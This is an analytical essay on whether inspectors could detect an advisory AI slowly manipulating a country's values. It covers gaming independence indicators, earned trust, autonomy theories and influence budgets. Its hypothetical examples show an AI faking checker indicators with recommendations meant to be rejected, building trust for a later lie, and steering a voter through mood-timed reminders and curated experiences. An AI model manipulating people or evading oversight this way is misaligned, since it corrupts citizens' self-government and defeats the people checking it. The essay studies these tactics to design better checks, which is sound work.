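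Dai has also suggested that AIs should learn values from people living in a safe and familiar environment, and ignore any corrupted preferences that develop outside it. Shah was sceptical, and in many circumstances would rather trust people who have to live with the consequences than people judging from afar. Isolated checkers would have the same drawback. Someone who had spent twenty years away from the AI might be free of its influence but know too little about the hospitals to judge whether her neighbours had good reasons to trust it.

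### When the AI knows what the checkers measure

If no one can identify manipulation directly, checkers might rely on indicators instead. But both sides of an agreement would normally know what counts as evidence of a breach, so the AI could aim to do well on those indicators. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose checkers count how often ministers reject the AI's recommendations, and treat a rejection rate of at least 10% as a sign of independence. In this invented example, 80% of unmanipulated countries reach that rate before the AI learns of the test, and 20% of manipulated ones do. A checker who begins with a 10% estimate of manipulation and sees her country pass can lower it to about 2.7%:

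(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.027

Once the checkers publish the test, a manipulative AI can add some recommendations that it expects ministers to reject, such as repainting all the trains. Ministers turn these down, feel independent and accept the rest. If manipulated countries then pass 80% of the time, as unmanipulated ones do, a pass is no evidence either way and the checkers' estimate stays at 10%.

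A more capable AI makes this problem worse. Rejection rates and independence may be correlated across ordinary governments, but an AI that can search a vast number of strategies is likely to find some under which the correlation no longer holds.

Checkers could keep their indicators secret, although an AI that had advised them for years might guess what they were looking for. They could also choose indicators that the AI could fake only by giving up something substantial. If they counted only rejections of proposals that would give the AI more power, it could not pass by conceding on the trains. It would have to let ministers refuse it something it wanted, or at least appeared to want. Such an indicator might not reveal manipulation, but it could limit how much the AI gained from it. Goodhart's law is therefore the strongest objection to indicators that the AI can fake without giving up much.

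### Influence through earned trust

An AI may not need clever messages to manipulate people who already believe it. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that people who often talk to AI models, and treat them as colleagues or even partners, might come to trust and defer to them. Deferring to a very capable AI could be sensible if it has a good record.

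Imagine a minister who has received 1,000 pieces of advice from the AI, all of which proved correct. A standard rule for estimating the next result from a run of past ones puts the chance that its next statement is right at 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%. The AI now tells her that the head of the budget office has been hiding losses. Before hearing this, she thought there was a 2% chance of it. If she takes the AI to be right 99.9% of the time, whether or not there are losses, she should now be about 95% sure:

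(0.02 × 0.999) / (0.02 × 0.999 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.95

She would be only about 16% sure if the same words had come from a colleague who is right 90% of the time. The difference comes from the AI's 1,000 pieces of good advice, not from more persuasive wording, and a checker who reviewed that advice would find nothing to object to.

The minister may be wrong to assume that the next statement will be like the previous thousand. A good record is strong evidence against incompetence but much weaker evidence against an adviser that is building up trust for a later lie, like the man in Gorin's example. The AI might not need to lie. If it summarises her documents and chooses which ones she sees, it can emphasise the losses and leave out the explanation. If she asks for the case against its view, it can give her a weak one. If she consults her staff, their information may have come from the same AI.

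Democracies have survived human experts with biases and agendas partly because each expert usually advises only a few officials, who can ask another expert and still do most of the thinking themselves. An AI that advised every official and prepared most of what they read would remove much of that protection. Checkers could easily measure how far officials defer to the AI, but this would not by itself show manipulation, because deference would be common under an honest AI too.

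### Doubts about superhuman persuasion

Some people doubt that any AI could become vastly better than humans at changing minds. One reason is that some skills have low ceilings. Nobody can be much better than a competent adult at noughts and crosses, whereas chess allows enormous differences in ability. Persuasion may have a fairly low ceiling because it depends on moods, rivals and chance events that even a superintelligent AI could not predict, and because people resist when they sense hostility. Successful politicians often seem to have suited their moment, and few have repeated their success in very different conditions. Evolution may also have brought humans closer to the ceiling in persuasion than in mathematics, since persuading others has long helped them to reproduce.

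However, some humans are already far more persuasive than others. Most people are probably susceptible to some salesman, preacher or politician, though none of them can win over everybody. An AI that could use whichever approach suited each listener would be more persuasive than any of them. The evidence so far is mixed. Import AI (2026) reports a study in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, while Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found that LLMs persuaded only some people, partly through their trust in AI.

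The doubts about AI persuasion are reasons to think an AI couldn't talk anyone into anything in an afternoon, but influencing people over twenty years would require much less persuasive power. If 35% of voters initially favour letting the AI set the budget, a net gain of one percentage point a year would bring support to 55% in that time. A low limit on persuasion would still help the checkers, because a manipulator that could not achieve its aims quickly would have to avoid detection for longer.

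### How much the sceptical argument needs

Another commenter on Dai's post argued that if humans could never recognise some corrupted values as corrupted, the problem is hopeless, because any solution would have to recognise them. But if humans can recognise all corrupted values, the commenter argued, then people's full and considered values are immune to corruption, and an AI that modelled those values accurately would be immune too.

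The dilemma leaves out the cases that matter most to a checker, where people recognise the corruption too late. Former cult members often see what happened to them, but only after giving away their savings. A country might likewise work out in year 40 how the AI won the budget vote in year 20, and by then the country might be unable to take the power back.

More recently, Dai suggested in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it reliable. A good account of this might supply the missing criterion for telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Based on progress in comparable fields, Dai thinks a solution could take several decades or more and may not arrive in time without a long pause in AI development. In the same discussion, one person replied that theoretical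 computer science has finally made such problems tractable, and another that questions about values have no correct answers. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes human-AI safety among the problems that need more attention.

To show that checking is impossible in principle, a sceptic would need to establish both that nobody could recognise the manipulation, however much time they had, and that the AI would leave no evidence of it in its records or internal workings. Dai's argument is mainly about the limits of human judgment. It establishes neither point, and gives little reason to think that inspecting the AI would fail.

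A narrower claim is easier to defend, that checkers could not detect manipulation in time by studying people alone. It assumes that the AI can mislead people who reason well, that it can predict which indicators checkers will use, and that it can easily imitate those indicators. Shah's defence of explicit reasoning weakens the first assumption a little, though much less where the AI selects the facts or has earned people's trust. Indicators that are hard to fake weaken the last assumption more. Doubts about superhuman persuasion are mainly reasons to think the AI would change people's minds more slowly.

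Even poor checks might deter an AI that had something to lose. If each annual inspection had an independent 5% chance of exposing manipulation, the chance of at least one exposure in twenty years would be about 64%. But the inspections would probably not be independent, because the AI could learn from each one it passed, and the inspectors might trust it more every year.

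## The view that legitimate and induced changes in values can be told apart

People's values change through schooling, friendship, argument, illness and age, so a non-manipulation term can't forbid all change in values, just as it can't forbid all influence. The parties only need to forbid induced drift, which is change in values that the AI causes in a way the agreement rules out. Several philosophers think induced drift differs from ordinary change in how a value came about, not in what the value is. If they are right, a checker has to find out how a country's new values came about but doesn't have to decide whether they are good.

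Hanna and Piet are hypothetical voters in the country that let its AI set the budget. Both used to believe that people should govern themselves even if they do it badly, and both now believe that competent government matters more than self-government. Hanna gradually changed her mind over four years of attending budget meetings as a board member of her local hospital and arguing about them with her brother. Piet changed his mind over the same four years because the AI deliberately steered him towards the new view, without telling him anything false. It brought up his miserable year as treasurer of a football club whenever he was tired, introduced him to people who already held the new view, and responded slightly more warmly when he repeated what they said. Hanna and Piet now give the same reasons for their view in nearly the same words.

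### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt, whose work shaped much of this debate, started from the observation that people put considerable effort into finding out what they are really like and deciding whether anything can be done about it (Frankfurt 2005). The political theorist Christian Rostbøll discusses Frankfurt's example of an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving, and is moved by it against his will. The craving is a first-order desire, and the wish to resist it is a higher-order one. On the theory of autonomy that grew out of such cases, people govern themselves when they act on desires that their higher-order desires endorse.

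Hanna endorses her new value, but so does Piet. He wants competent government above all, and he is glad that he does. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result. Wenzel, in *Manipulated Agents*, quotes him as writing that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". But Frankfurt was asking whether people are morally responsible for what they do. The AI may have broken its promise in the way it won Piet over, even if he is fully responsible for his vote.

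Endorsement is hard to use as a check mainly because the values people use to judge a change may themselves be products of it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, retells Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her higher-order desire to be obedient is the one that most likely came from her upbringing. Asking whether a still higher desire endorses it raises the same question about that desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes this regress, and adds that a manipulator could even make someone's endorsements highly responsive to reasons. Piet might therefore defend his new value well and sensibly revise its details even if he had been manipulated into it.

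A manipulator also doesn't need to stop people from reflecting. Weimer (2009) points out in *Beyond History* that a manipulator could make an implanted value so central to his victim's identity that she judges the rest of her life by it and seldom judges the value itself. Something like this seems to happen in cults. Metz cites several men in the Heaven's Gate cult who volunteered for castration in line with their beliefs (*Unlearning Agency*).

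A lack of endorsement can still be evidence of manipulation. In a story by Alfred Mele, quoted in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, a team of psychologists erases the values of a very kind woman, Sally, while she sleeps, and gives her those of a killer. They leave her memory alone, so she wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill a neighbour. If thousands of voters were similarly baffled by their own wishes, a checker would have good evidence that something had gone wrong. But an AI that changed people's values slowly could avoid surprising them. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that even transformative experiences can build up gradually, and the AI spent four years on Piet. The absence of widespread inner conflict would therefore be almost no evidence that the AI had behaved well.

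### Accepting how a desire arose

John Christman tried to repair the endorsement account by considering how a desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) sets out Christman's original conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Nothing can have inhibited her self-reflection at the time, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

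This version seems to separate the two voters. Hanna knew what was happening to her on the hospital board and carried on. Piet still cared about self-government in the first year, and he would surely have objected if he had noticed the AI choosing his tired evenings to mention the football club. It helps that the test relies on the earlier Piet, whose values the AI had barely changed. However, people also resist good changes. A bigot may resent every step by which friendship with a neighbour makes him less bigoted. And since Piet did not notice, the checker has to work out what he would have done, which requires knowing a great deal about his state of mind at the time.

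In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman gives a later version, in which a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how she acquired it would make her disavow it. Christman imagines a committed revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would now reject her devotion, it was not autonomous. The test is how she feels about the trait in light of its history. She may still object to the history itself, as someone can think her parents were too strict and still accept the character they gave her.

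A checker could run this test by telling Piet what the AI did. He might disavow his new value, which would be strong evidence against the AI. But he might instead be furious with the AI but keep the value because he thinks it is correct. He would then be autonomous on Christman's account, even though the AI had done what the parties meant to forbid. Or he might not be upset at all, if the AI had also taught him over the years that it doesn't matter where an idea comes from.

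Weimer raises a general form of this last problem with "psychological twins", two people whose minds are exactly alike, though one developed normally and brainwashers produced the other. Both twins will react to the same story in the same way, since each twin's reaction depends on her present mind. Christman also requires that the reflection itself be free of distorting factors, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that left little opportunity to raise questions. This requirement helps because a checker can find out, without looking into Piet's mind, whether he had any source of news besides the AI. But it does not help much if he had plenty of sources and the AI only influenced how he used them.

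The test could also do some damage. Christman considers a woman who tells her partner that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. Even if she concludes that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake them both. Hanna might likewise start to doubt a sound conviction just because an inspector asked her to examine its origins.

### Values changed overnight, and values given from the start

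Mele's own view puts more weight on what actually happened. In one pair of cases, the psychologists give kind Sally the values of the killer, Chuck, and she acts badly the next day. Mele blames Chuck for acting on those values but not Sally, although their minds are alike in the relevant respects that day. In the reverse case, the manipulators give Chuck Sally's good values, and Mele thinks he deserves no praise for acting on them. This verdict would help answer an AI that defended itself by pointing out that it had made everyone kinder.

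Not everyone accepts these verdicts. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* discusses Billy, a good father whom manipulators make selfish overnight, and suggests that the change might reduce, but not remove, his blame for neglecting his children. The dispute is about how much Billy is to blame, though, and both sides can agree that the manipulators wronged him.

Mele holds that people are under a kind of compulsion if they acquire a value in a way that bypasses their capacity to control their own mental lives and are then practically unable to shed it. Sally fits this description well. Piet does not, because the AI influenced him through conversations and friends, which engaged his capacity to think, and he could probably still change his mind. The AI's influence on Piet may still have been improper, since Mele offers these conditions as sufficient for compulsion and does not claim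 that influence is improper only when they are met. But a clause modelled on Mele's cases would be about as narrow as a literal ban on bypassing reason.

The requirement that people be able to shed a value covers cases that a test of the value's origin would miss. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict for research, later decides to stop, and finds that she can't. She acquired the craving autonomously but no longer has it autonomously. Weimer concludes that people must both develop and maintain their values autonomously. If Hanna began to have doubts in her sixth year and the AI steered her away from the friend who shares them, the AI would be improperly keeping her value in place, even though its origin was good. A non-manipulation term should forbid that too, even though a survey would show no change in her values.

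Legitimate and induced changes in values are harder to tell apart in children. In another of Mele's cases, a demon with superhuman powers designs a zygote so that the resulting man, Ernie, will commit a certain crime thirty years later. Ernie has no earlier values for the demon to overwrite. Mele is undecided about whether Ernie is responsible, and Wenzel reports that people's intuitions vary with how much power the designer has. By the twentieth year, the AI would have taught many young voters since childhood, and they would have no earlier adult values for a checker to compare with their present ones.

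### Sour grapes

An AI can also change what people value by changing what they can have. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, calls this adaptive preference formation, and asks why justice should consist in satisfying wants when the process that shaped them may have pre-empted the choice. The fox would say he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, but he thinks so only because he couldn't get them.

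The AI could have influenced Piet in this way without talking to him. It might have advised ministers to reduce the powers of local councils a little each year until attending a meeting was pointless. Piet would stop going, and might then decide that self-government had never been worth much. The philosopher David Enoch suggests that adaptive preferences may be preferences people form for the wrong kind of reason. The council's weakness gives Piet a reason to stay at home, but it does not show that self-government is worthless.

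Not all adaptation is suspect. Someone who realises she will never be a concert pianist may deliberately learn to care about teaching. Elster approves of this and calls it character planning, but has trouble saying exactly how it differs from sour grapes. The difference can't simply be that one process is conscious and the other isn't. As Colburn notes, people seldom consciously set out to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy.

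Colburn proposes that influence undermines autonomy when the explanation for a person's preference holds only as long as it is hidden from them. If the fox believes the grapes are sour because he cannot reach them, he cannot know that this is why he believes it. Similarly, Piet could not say, "I prefer competent government because the AI reminds me of the football club when I'm tired," and keep the view for that reason. He might keep the view after learning this, but he would need another reason for it. Hanna, by contrast, can give the true explanation of her view without weakening it.

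Colburn also observes that when an observer explains why someone holds a value, the explanation usually includes the person's own reason. If a man plays the harp because he thinks it worthwhile, an observer will mention that too. A checker could look for a mismatch between the two explanations across many people without reading anyone's mind. Suppose most people who hold the new value say better hospitals won them over. Suppose also that 60% of people adopted it in towns where hospitals improved and 58% where they did not, but 75% did where councils had lost their powers and only 40% where councils had kept them. The stated reason would then look doubtful. This would not prove manipulation, since people often misjudge their own motives, and the councils might have lost their powers for good reasons.

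### Changes that people cannot judge beforehand

A checker who ruled out every change that the earlier person would not have approved would be too strict, as L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches people what it is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also changes central features such as their core preferences. Falling in love for the first time is one example, and Paul also discusses becoming a parent. A woman who does not want children may have one and find that she would not give the child up for anything. She could not have judged life as a parent properly beforehand, and the preferences she uses to judge it afterwards came from becoming one.

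Bykvist (2015) explains in *Transformative Experience* that Paul's own solution is that such a choice can be rational if the person values discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. Hanna might have joined the hospital board for that reason, but Piet never chose to discover anything.

Agnes Callard gives a different account of how people can reasonably acquire values they don't yet have. Someone who takes a music class because she suspects she is missing something has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, which rests on a partial grasp of a value she hopes to understand better. Callard's term for working towards such a value is "aspiration". Aspiration often leaves evidence that can be dated, such as enrolment forms, borrowed books and questions to friends. If Hanna had told her brother before joining the board that she wanted to understand why the managers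 cared so much about competence, that would support her account. But many legitimate values arrive without aspiration, as when parents come to love an unplanned child. An AI could also plant the initial suspicion that something is missing, by remarking that people who have run a budget tend to see things differently.

Nora Ammann applies these ideas to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* and in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Ammann argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate value change or prevent legitimate change. Legitimacy here depends on how the change came about, just as a government's legitimacy can depend on how it came to power. Ammann proposes judging a change by how far the person directed it and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. A man who comes to love jazz by going to concerts because he suspects he is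 missing something meets this standard, but a woman whose cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make her love jazz does not. Someone who picks up the same taste from a recommendation algorithm falls in between.

Hanna could have resigned from the board at any time. Piet could have stopped talking to the AI, but that freedom did little for him because he did not know there was anything to stop. The standard therefore has to require that people know about the process and can leave it. Ammann presents the standard as a starting point, and the knowledge requirement needs more work because many ordinary influences, including most of what parents do, are also invisible to the people they change.

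### What record would be needed

These historical criteria work better than endorsement because they at least sometimes distinguish Hanna's case from Piet's. But a checker can apply them only if someone has kept a record. If Piet talked to the AI for an hour a day for four years, the transcripts would cover 1,460 hours, or about 13 million words at a normal speaking pace. Reading them would take a full-time checker roughly five months. She could read a sample instead, but if 200 remarks caused most of the change in Piet's values, a 1% sample would contain about two of them, and both would probably look like ordinary conversation.

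Transcripts also omit much that the checker would want to know, such as what else the AI could have said, why it chose what it did, and whom it arranged for Piet to meet. She would also need a record of what Piet thought at the time, because his memories may be no more reliable than his present values. A sample of citizens could write a statement each year of what they care about and why, and deposit it with someone other than the AI. If Piet were in the sample, his statements would show when his reasons changed, but not what caused the change.

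Even a complete record of Piet's life might not be enough to show whether his values changed legitimately. Suppose the AI had arranged for him to have the same four years as Hanna. It finds him a seat on a hospital board, correctly predicts what he will see there, and waits. He goes through the same meetings and arguments as she did and reaches the same conclusion. His history differs from hers only in that the AI intended the result.

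An AI that chooses people's experiences for the conclusions they will draw can mislead them much as it can by telling them only selected truths. It could send Piet to the best-run hospital in the country and never to a town where its own planning had failed. Some people would say that Piet has no complaint in this version, since he learned real facts and responded sensibly to them. If the parties want to forbid choosing experiences this way, the checker needs evidence of what the AI was trying to achieve, and studying Piet won't provide it.

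The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is very hard to say which past influences undermine autonomy without relying on the idea of autonomy being explained. The parties to an agreement can partly avoid this circularity by listing the methods they forbid.

### Asking people in advance

The people who will live under the agreement could help to write that list. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences, about what one's preferences should be, from preference-change preferences, about how one's preferences form. People could state the second kind in a survey before the AI began work. Piet might have said that he would accept arguments whose sources he could look up, and experiences he signed up for knowing their purpose, but not an adviser that timed its remarks to his moods. Twenty years later, a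 checker could compare the AI's conduct with his answer. This largely avoids the endorsement problem, because Piet would have set the standard before the AI influenced him.

One objection to advance consent is that it holds people to decisions they made when they knew less. Two centuries ago, most people would have refused in advance to let anyone change their views about the role of women, and it is good that their refusal could not bind their grandchildren. Paul's cases strengthen the objection, because even a thoughtful person cannot know what some new lives would be like.

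The objection is weaker if people consent to methods rather than outcomes. Someone who doesn't know which values are best can still reasonably refuse to let anyone change hers by deception. But methods can be unfamiliar too. In the twelfth year, the AI might offer a simulation in which people experience a week of a stranger's life, a method the founders' list would not cover. Forbidding it because it is new could block a great deal of moral progress.

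The agreement would therefore need a way to revise the list, and each revision would raise the endorsement problem again. For example, suppose people rate how much authority over public money the AI should have on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 10 when the agreement begins. If people approve any new method each year that they expect to move the average by no more than 3 points, it could reach 70 after twenty years. The original population would have rejected that level outright, but voters would have consented to the change each year. The parties could limit this drift by measuring each revision against the original starting point as well as the previous year's, but that would give some power back to the founders, despite their ignorance.

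Franklin and colleagues also note that people may not report their true preferences in surveys and that the wording of a question can influence the answer, so the AI should have no part in drafting it. Nobody can survey children who have not been born. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a way around some of these problems. They argue that it is unclear what it means to align an AI with a person whose preferences change. Instead, they think AIs should meet standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A public standard for AI advisers could cover children and newcomers, as rules for teachers and doctors already do, though the country would still have to revise it from time to time.

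### What a checker could apply from outside

| Criterion | Hanna | Piet | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by higher-order desires | Passes | Passes | Interviews about present attitudes |
| No resistance to the change as it happened | Passes | Probably fails | What Piet would have done if he had noticed |
| No disavowal on learning the history | Probably passes | Depends on what else the AI changed | A true history, and an undistorted reaction to it |
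| No bypassing of self-control | Passes | Probably passes | How the influence worked on his mind, and whether he can drop the value |
| No explanation that has to stay hidden | Passes | Fails | The real cause of the value |
| Aspiration | Passes if she was seeking the value | Fails, unless the AI planted the wish | Dated evidence of effort, and where the wish came from |
| Ability to steer the change | Passes | Fails, because he did not know of it | What choices he had, and what he knew |
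| Methods agreed in advance | Passes | Fails if the list covers what the AI did | The list, and a record of the AI's conduct |

Endorsement is the easiest of these to observe and the least informative. Tests of resistance, disavowal, bypassing and hidden explanations depend on what happened, or would have happened, in Piet's mind. An outside checker can gather clues, such as his yearly statements or a mismatch between the reasons people give and the places where values changed, but she will rarely be sure about any one person. Aspiration and the ability to steer are easier for her to check, because enrolments, resignations and alternative sources of advice leave public traces.

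A list of permitted methods is the criterion best suited to an outside checker, because she can find a breach without settling whether Piet's value is really his own, a question philosophers may never agree on. She still needs a record of the AI's conduct that the AI could not edit. If whether a method is permitted depends on the AI's purpose, she also needs some evidence of that purpose.

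## The view that preference change can be measured against a baseline

A checker may never get a trustworthy record of how the AI behaved. She could instead compare how far people's preferences have moved with a baseline, which is how far they would have moved without the AI's influence. An agreement could limit the difference, and nobody would have to decide whether a particular voter changed her mind legitimately.

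Suppose the average rating of how much authority the AI should have over public money rises from 10 to 40 out of 100 in twenty years. If it would have risen to 20 anyway, because ministers were managing the budget badly, the AI is responsible for 20 of the 30 points. The checker can measure the current rating with a survey, but she can only estimate what it would have been without the AI's influence.

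### Preferences as something an AI acts on

Most models of AI decision-making give the AI a fixed goal to pursue in a changing world. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the person change as well. Their model describes each moment by the state of the world, s, and the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the AI takes an action a, both can change, and the model gives the probability of each possible next situation:

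T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An AI that recommends a video may change what the viewer wants next as well as what is on the screen. How a person judges the AI's actions depends on their state of mind, so the same action can be good by their old preferences and bad by their new ones.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob never wants to see them, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who always wants more. The first showing scores −100 by the preferences he has at the time, and each later one scores 100. An AI that maximises the running total will convert him if it has more than two steps. An AI that goes only by his initial preferences will not show him any, but if he is already a believer at the start, it will keep him one, even if he later starts to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI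 and find that each either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or makes the AI far too cautious.

They define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. The AI influences someone if her preferences are likely to develop differently from how they would under inaction. Their most cautious criterion allows some influence, but only if every state of mind the person could reach rates the AI's policy, π, at least as highly as inaction:

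EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_inaction) for every θ

EU_θ is the policy's expected total score under the preferences in θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it could not improve for any state of mind without making it worse for another.

Inaction always passes this test, because the test compares each policy with inaction. In Bob's case nothing else passes, since the original Bob rates any showing as worse than none. A policy fails if it is worse than inaction according to any preference that a person could come to have. A superintelligent AI could probably talk people into almost any preference, including an objection to well-run hospitals, so nearly everything useful it might do would fail. Carroll and colleagues accept that their criterion is very conservative, and suggest that if no other policy passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice comes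 too late for a country whose AI has been scheduling operations for twenty years. It is also unclear what would count as inaction there, since patients would die if the AI stopped.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that influence is natural and unavoidable, and propose limiting its size. They compare the AI's actual policy, π, with a baseline policy, π₀. The gap at time t is the distance d between the preferences one would expect under each:

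Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

They then set two limits, a cumulative budget B and a limit per step, δ_max:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

If the AI widens the gap by one point a year on the 100-point scale, the gap reaches 20 points in the twentieth year and the running total is 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but the formula caps the size of the gap at each moment. With δ_max set at 5, this AI would breach the limit in the sixth year. If the parties instead limited the gap's growth to one point a year, the AI would never breach the limit, even though it had moved people by 20 points. The parties would probably want to limit both the gap and its growth.

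Under the cumulative budget, a 10-point shift in the first year that lasts twenty years uses 200 points, but the same shift in the year of the budget vote uses only 10. An AI that needed to win a single vote could therefore save its influence until then. The cap on the gap also helps here, provided it is low enough to keep the AI from swinging a close vote.

Averages can also hide large shifts in opinion. If the AI moved half the voters up by 20 points and the other half down by 20, the average would not change. If it moved only the 3% who were likely to decide the vote, the same 20-point shift would raise the average by just 0.6 points. Checkers would need to compare whole distributions of opinion and look separately at small groups with a lot of power, such as ministers.

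Kanwal and Tran add a test of later endorsement. They write τ for everything that happened and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end, and require that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how strongly she would then prefer some readily available alternative to what happened, and ε is the dissatisfaction the parties are willing to tolerate. Alone, this has the usual problem with endorsement, that the AI may have shaped the preferences she judges by. Bob the believer would be delighted with his conversion. It works better in combination with the limits on distance, because someone whose preferences have stayed close to the baseline will judge the AI much as she would have done without its influence.

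All these limits depend on the baseline π₀, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also recognise that people's preferences may be on a harmful course without the AI, as with addiction or discrimination. An AI would use up its budget just as fast by talking people out of racism as by talking them into obedience.

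A measure based only on distance shows how much the AI changed people but not whether it manipulated them. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can retell Bob's story so that the influence looks desirable without altering the mathematics. An influence budget would therefore allow manipulation that changes people a little and forbid honest advice that changes them a lot. It might still suit parties who mainly feared a large change, because it would limit what the AI could gain by manipulating people even if nobody detected the manipulation.

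### Preference stability as an indicator

Because the baseline is so hard to observe, a checker might treat stable preferences as a sign that the AI has left people alone. Psychologists measure stability with test-retest studies, in which they ask people the same question twice and see how often the answers agree.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with hypothetical decisions about kidney transplants. Participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including child dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants had up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not remember them. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least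 three sessions.

On average, these people changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, even though nobody was trying to persuade them. They changed it more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some of the instability may have been carelessness, but people also answered less consistently when they took more of the patients' features into account. Others relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

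Noise at this level makes it hard to identify manipulated individuals. Suppose an AI has changed the minds and answers of 5% of voters, and 15% of the rest change their answers for ordinary reasons. Out of every 100 voters, 5 have changed because of the AI and about 14 for other reasons, so the AI caused only about a quarter of the changes. A checker could improve on this by also using repeated pairs. These would show how often people contradict themselves within a single session, when their values have had little time to change, and she could then look for change beyond that level. However, Kanwal and Tran review evidence that answering questions can itself shape preferences, so she would have to question each person in the comparison equally often.

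She would also have to decide whether to measure what people say or what they choose. Survey answers can be unreliable, and choices are ambiguous. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and how rational that person is from behaviour without assumptions about what people ought to want or do. A voter who hands the AI the budget may have come to want that, or may still want self-government and have misjudged how the vote would affect it.

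Even a perfect measure of stability would not reveal manipulation, because preferences that an AI has changed can be stable afterwards. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot. When the persuasive chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot stayed at about 5.4 throughout. Someone who first surveyed these people just after the conversations would have found no significant change over the next two weeks in either case, and might have concluded that the chatbots had no effect.

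The study was small, and only 47 people returned for the follow-up. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift by chance when people give them again. This drift could explain the shift, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. Other induced changes fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of persuasive conversations with GPT-4o on people's political opinions remained a month later. A manipulator could maintain such an effect with regular reminders, and the person's opinion would then look steady.

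An AI can also manipulate people by preventing change, as when it keeps Bob a believer. But preferences often change without any manipulation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) mentions cultural drift, generational replacement and sudden changes in circumstances. If a country's values hadn't moved at all in twenty years, that might be a reason for suspicion. Stability and change are therefore both poor indicators of manipulation, and a checker has to compare today's voters with what they would otherwise have been like, rather than only with voters at the start.

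### Keeping some people away from the AI

The most direct way to observe the baseline is to have a group of people live without the AI. Ageing, recessions and scandals would affect this group and everyone else in much the same way if the parties chose its members at random, so any later difference between the two groups, beyond what chance could explain, would be the AI's effect.

Existing studies show why the comparison group has to be truly unexposed. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day experiment, run with OpenAI, that randomly assigned 981 people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Overall, the share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants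 could pick both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 points in the open-ended group, and fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group.

This is good evidence that the topic made a difference. It can't show the full effect of using ChatGPT, because every group used it, and any change common to all of them would not appear in the comparison. Dropout is another problem. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, and losses over twenty years would be much worse. Among those analyzed, 31.6% of the personal group already preferred an AI at the start, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large in groups of this size, so uneven dropout may partly explain it.

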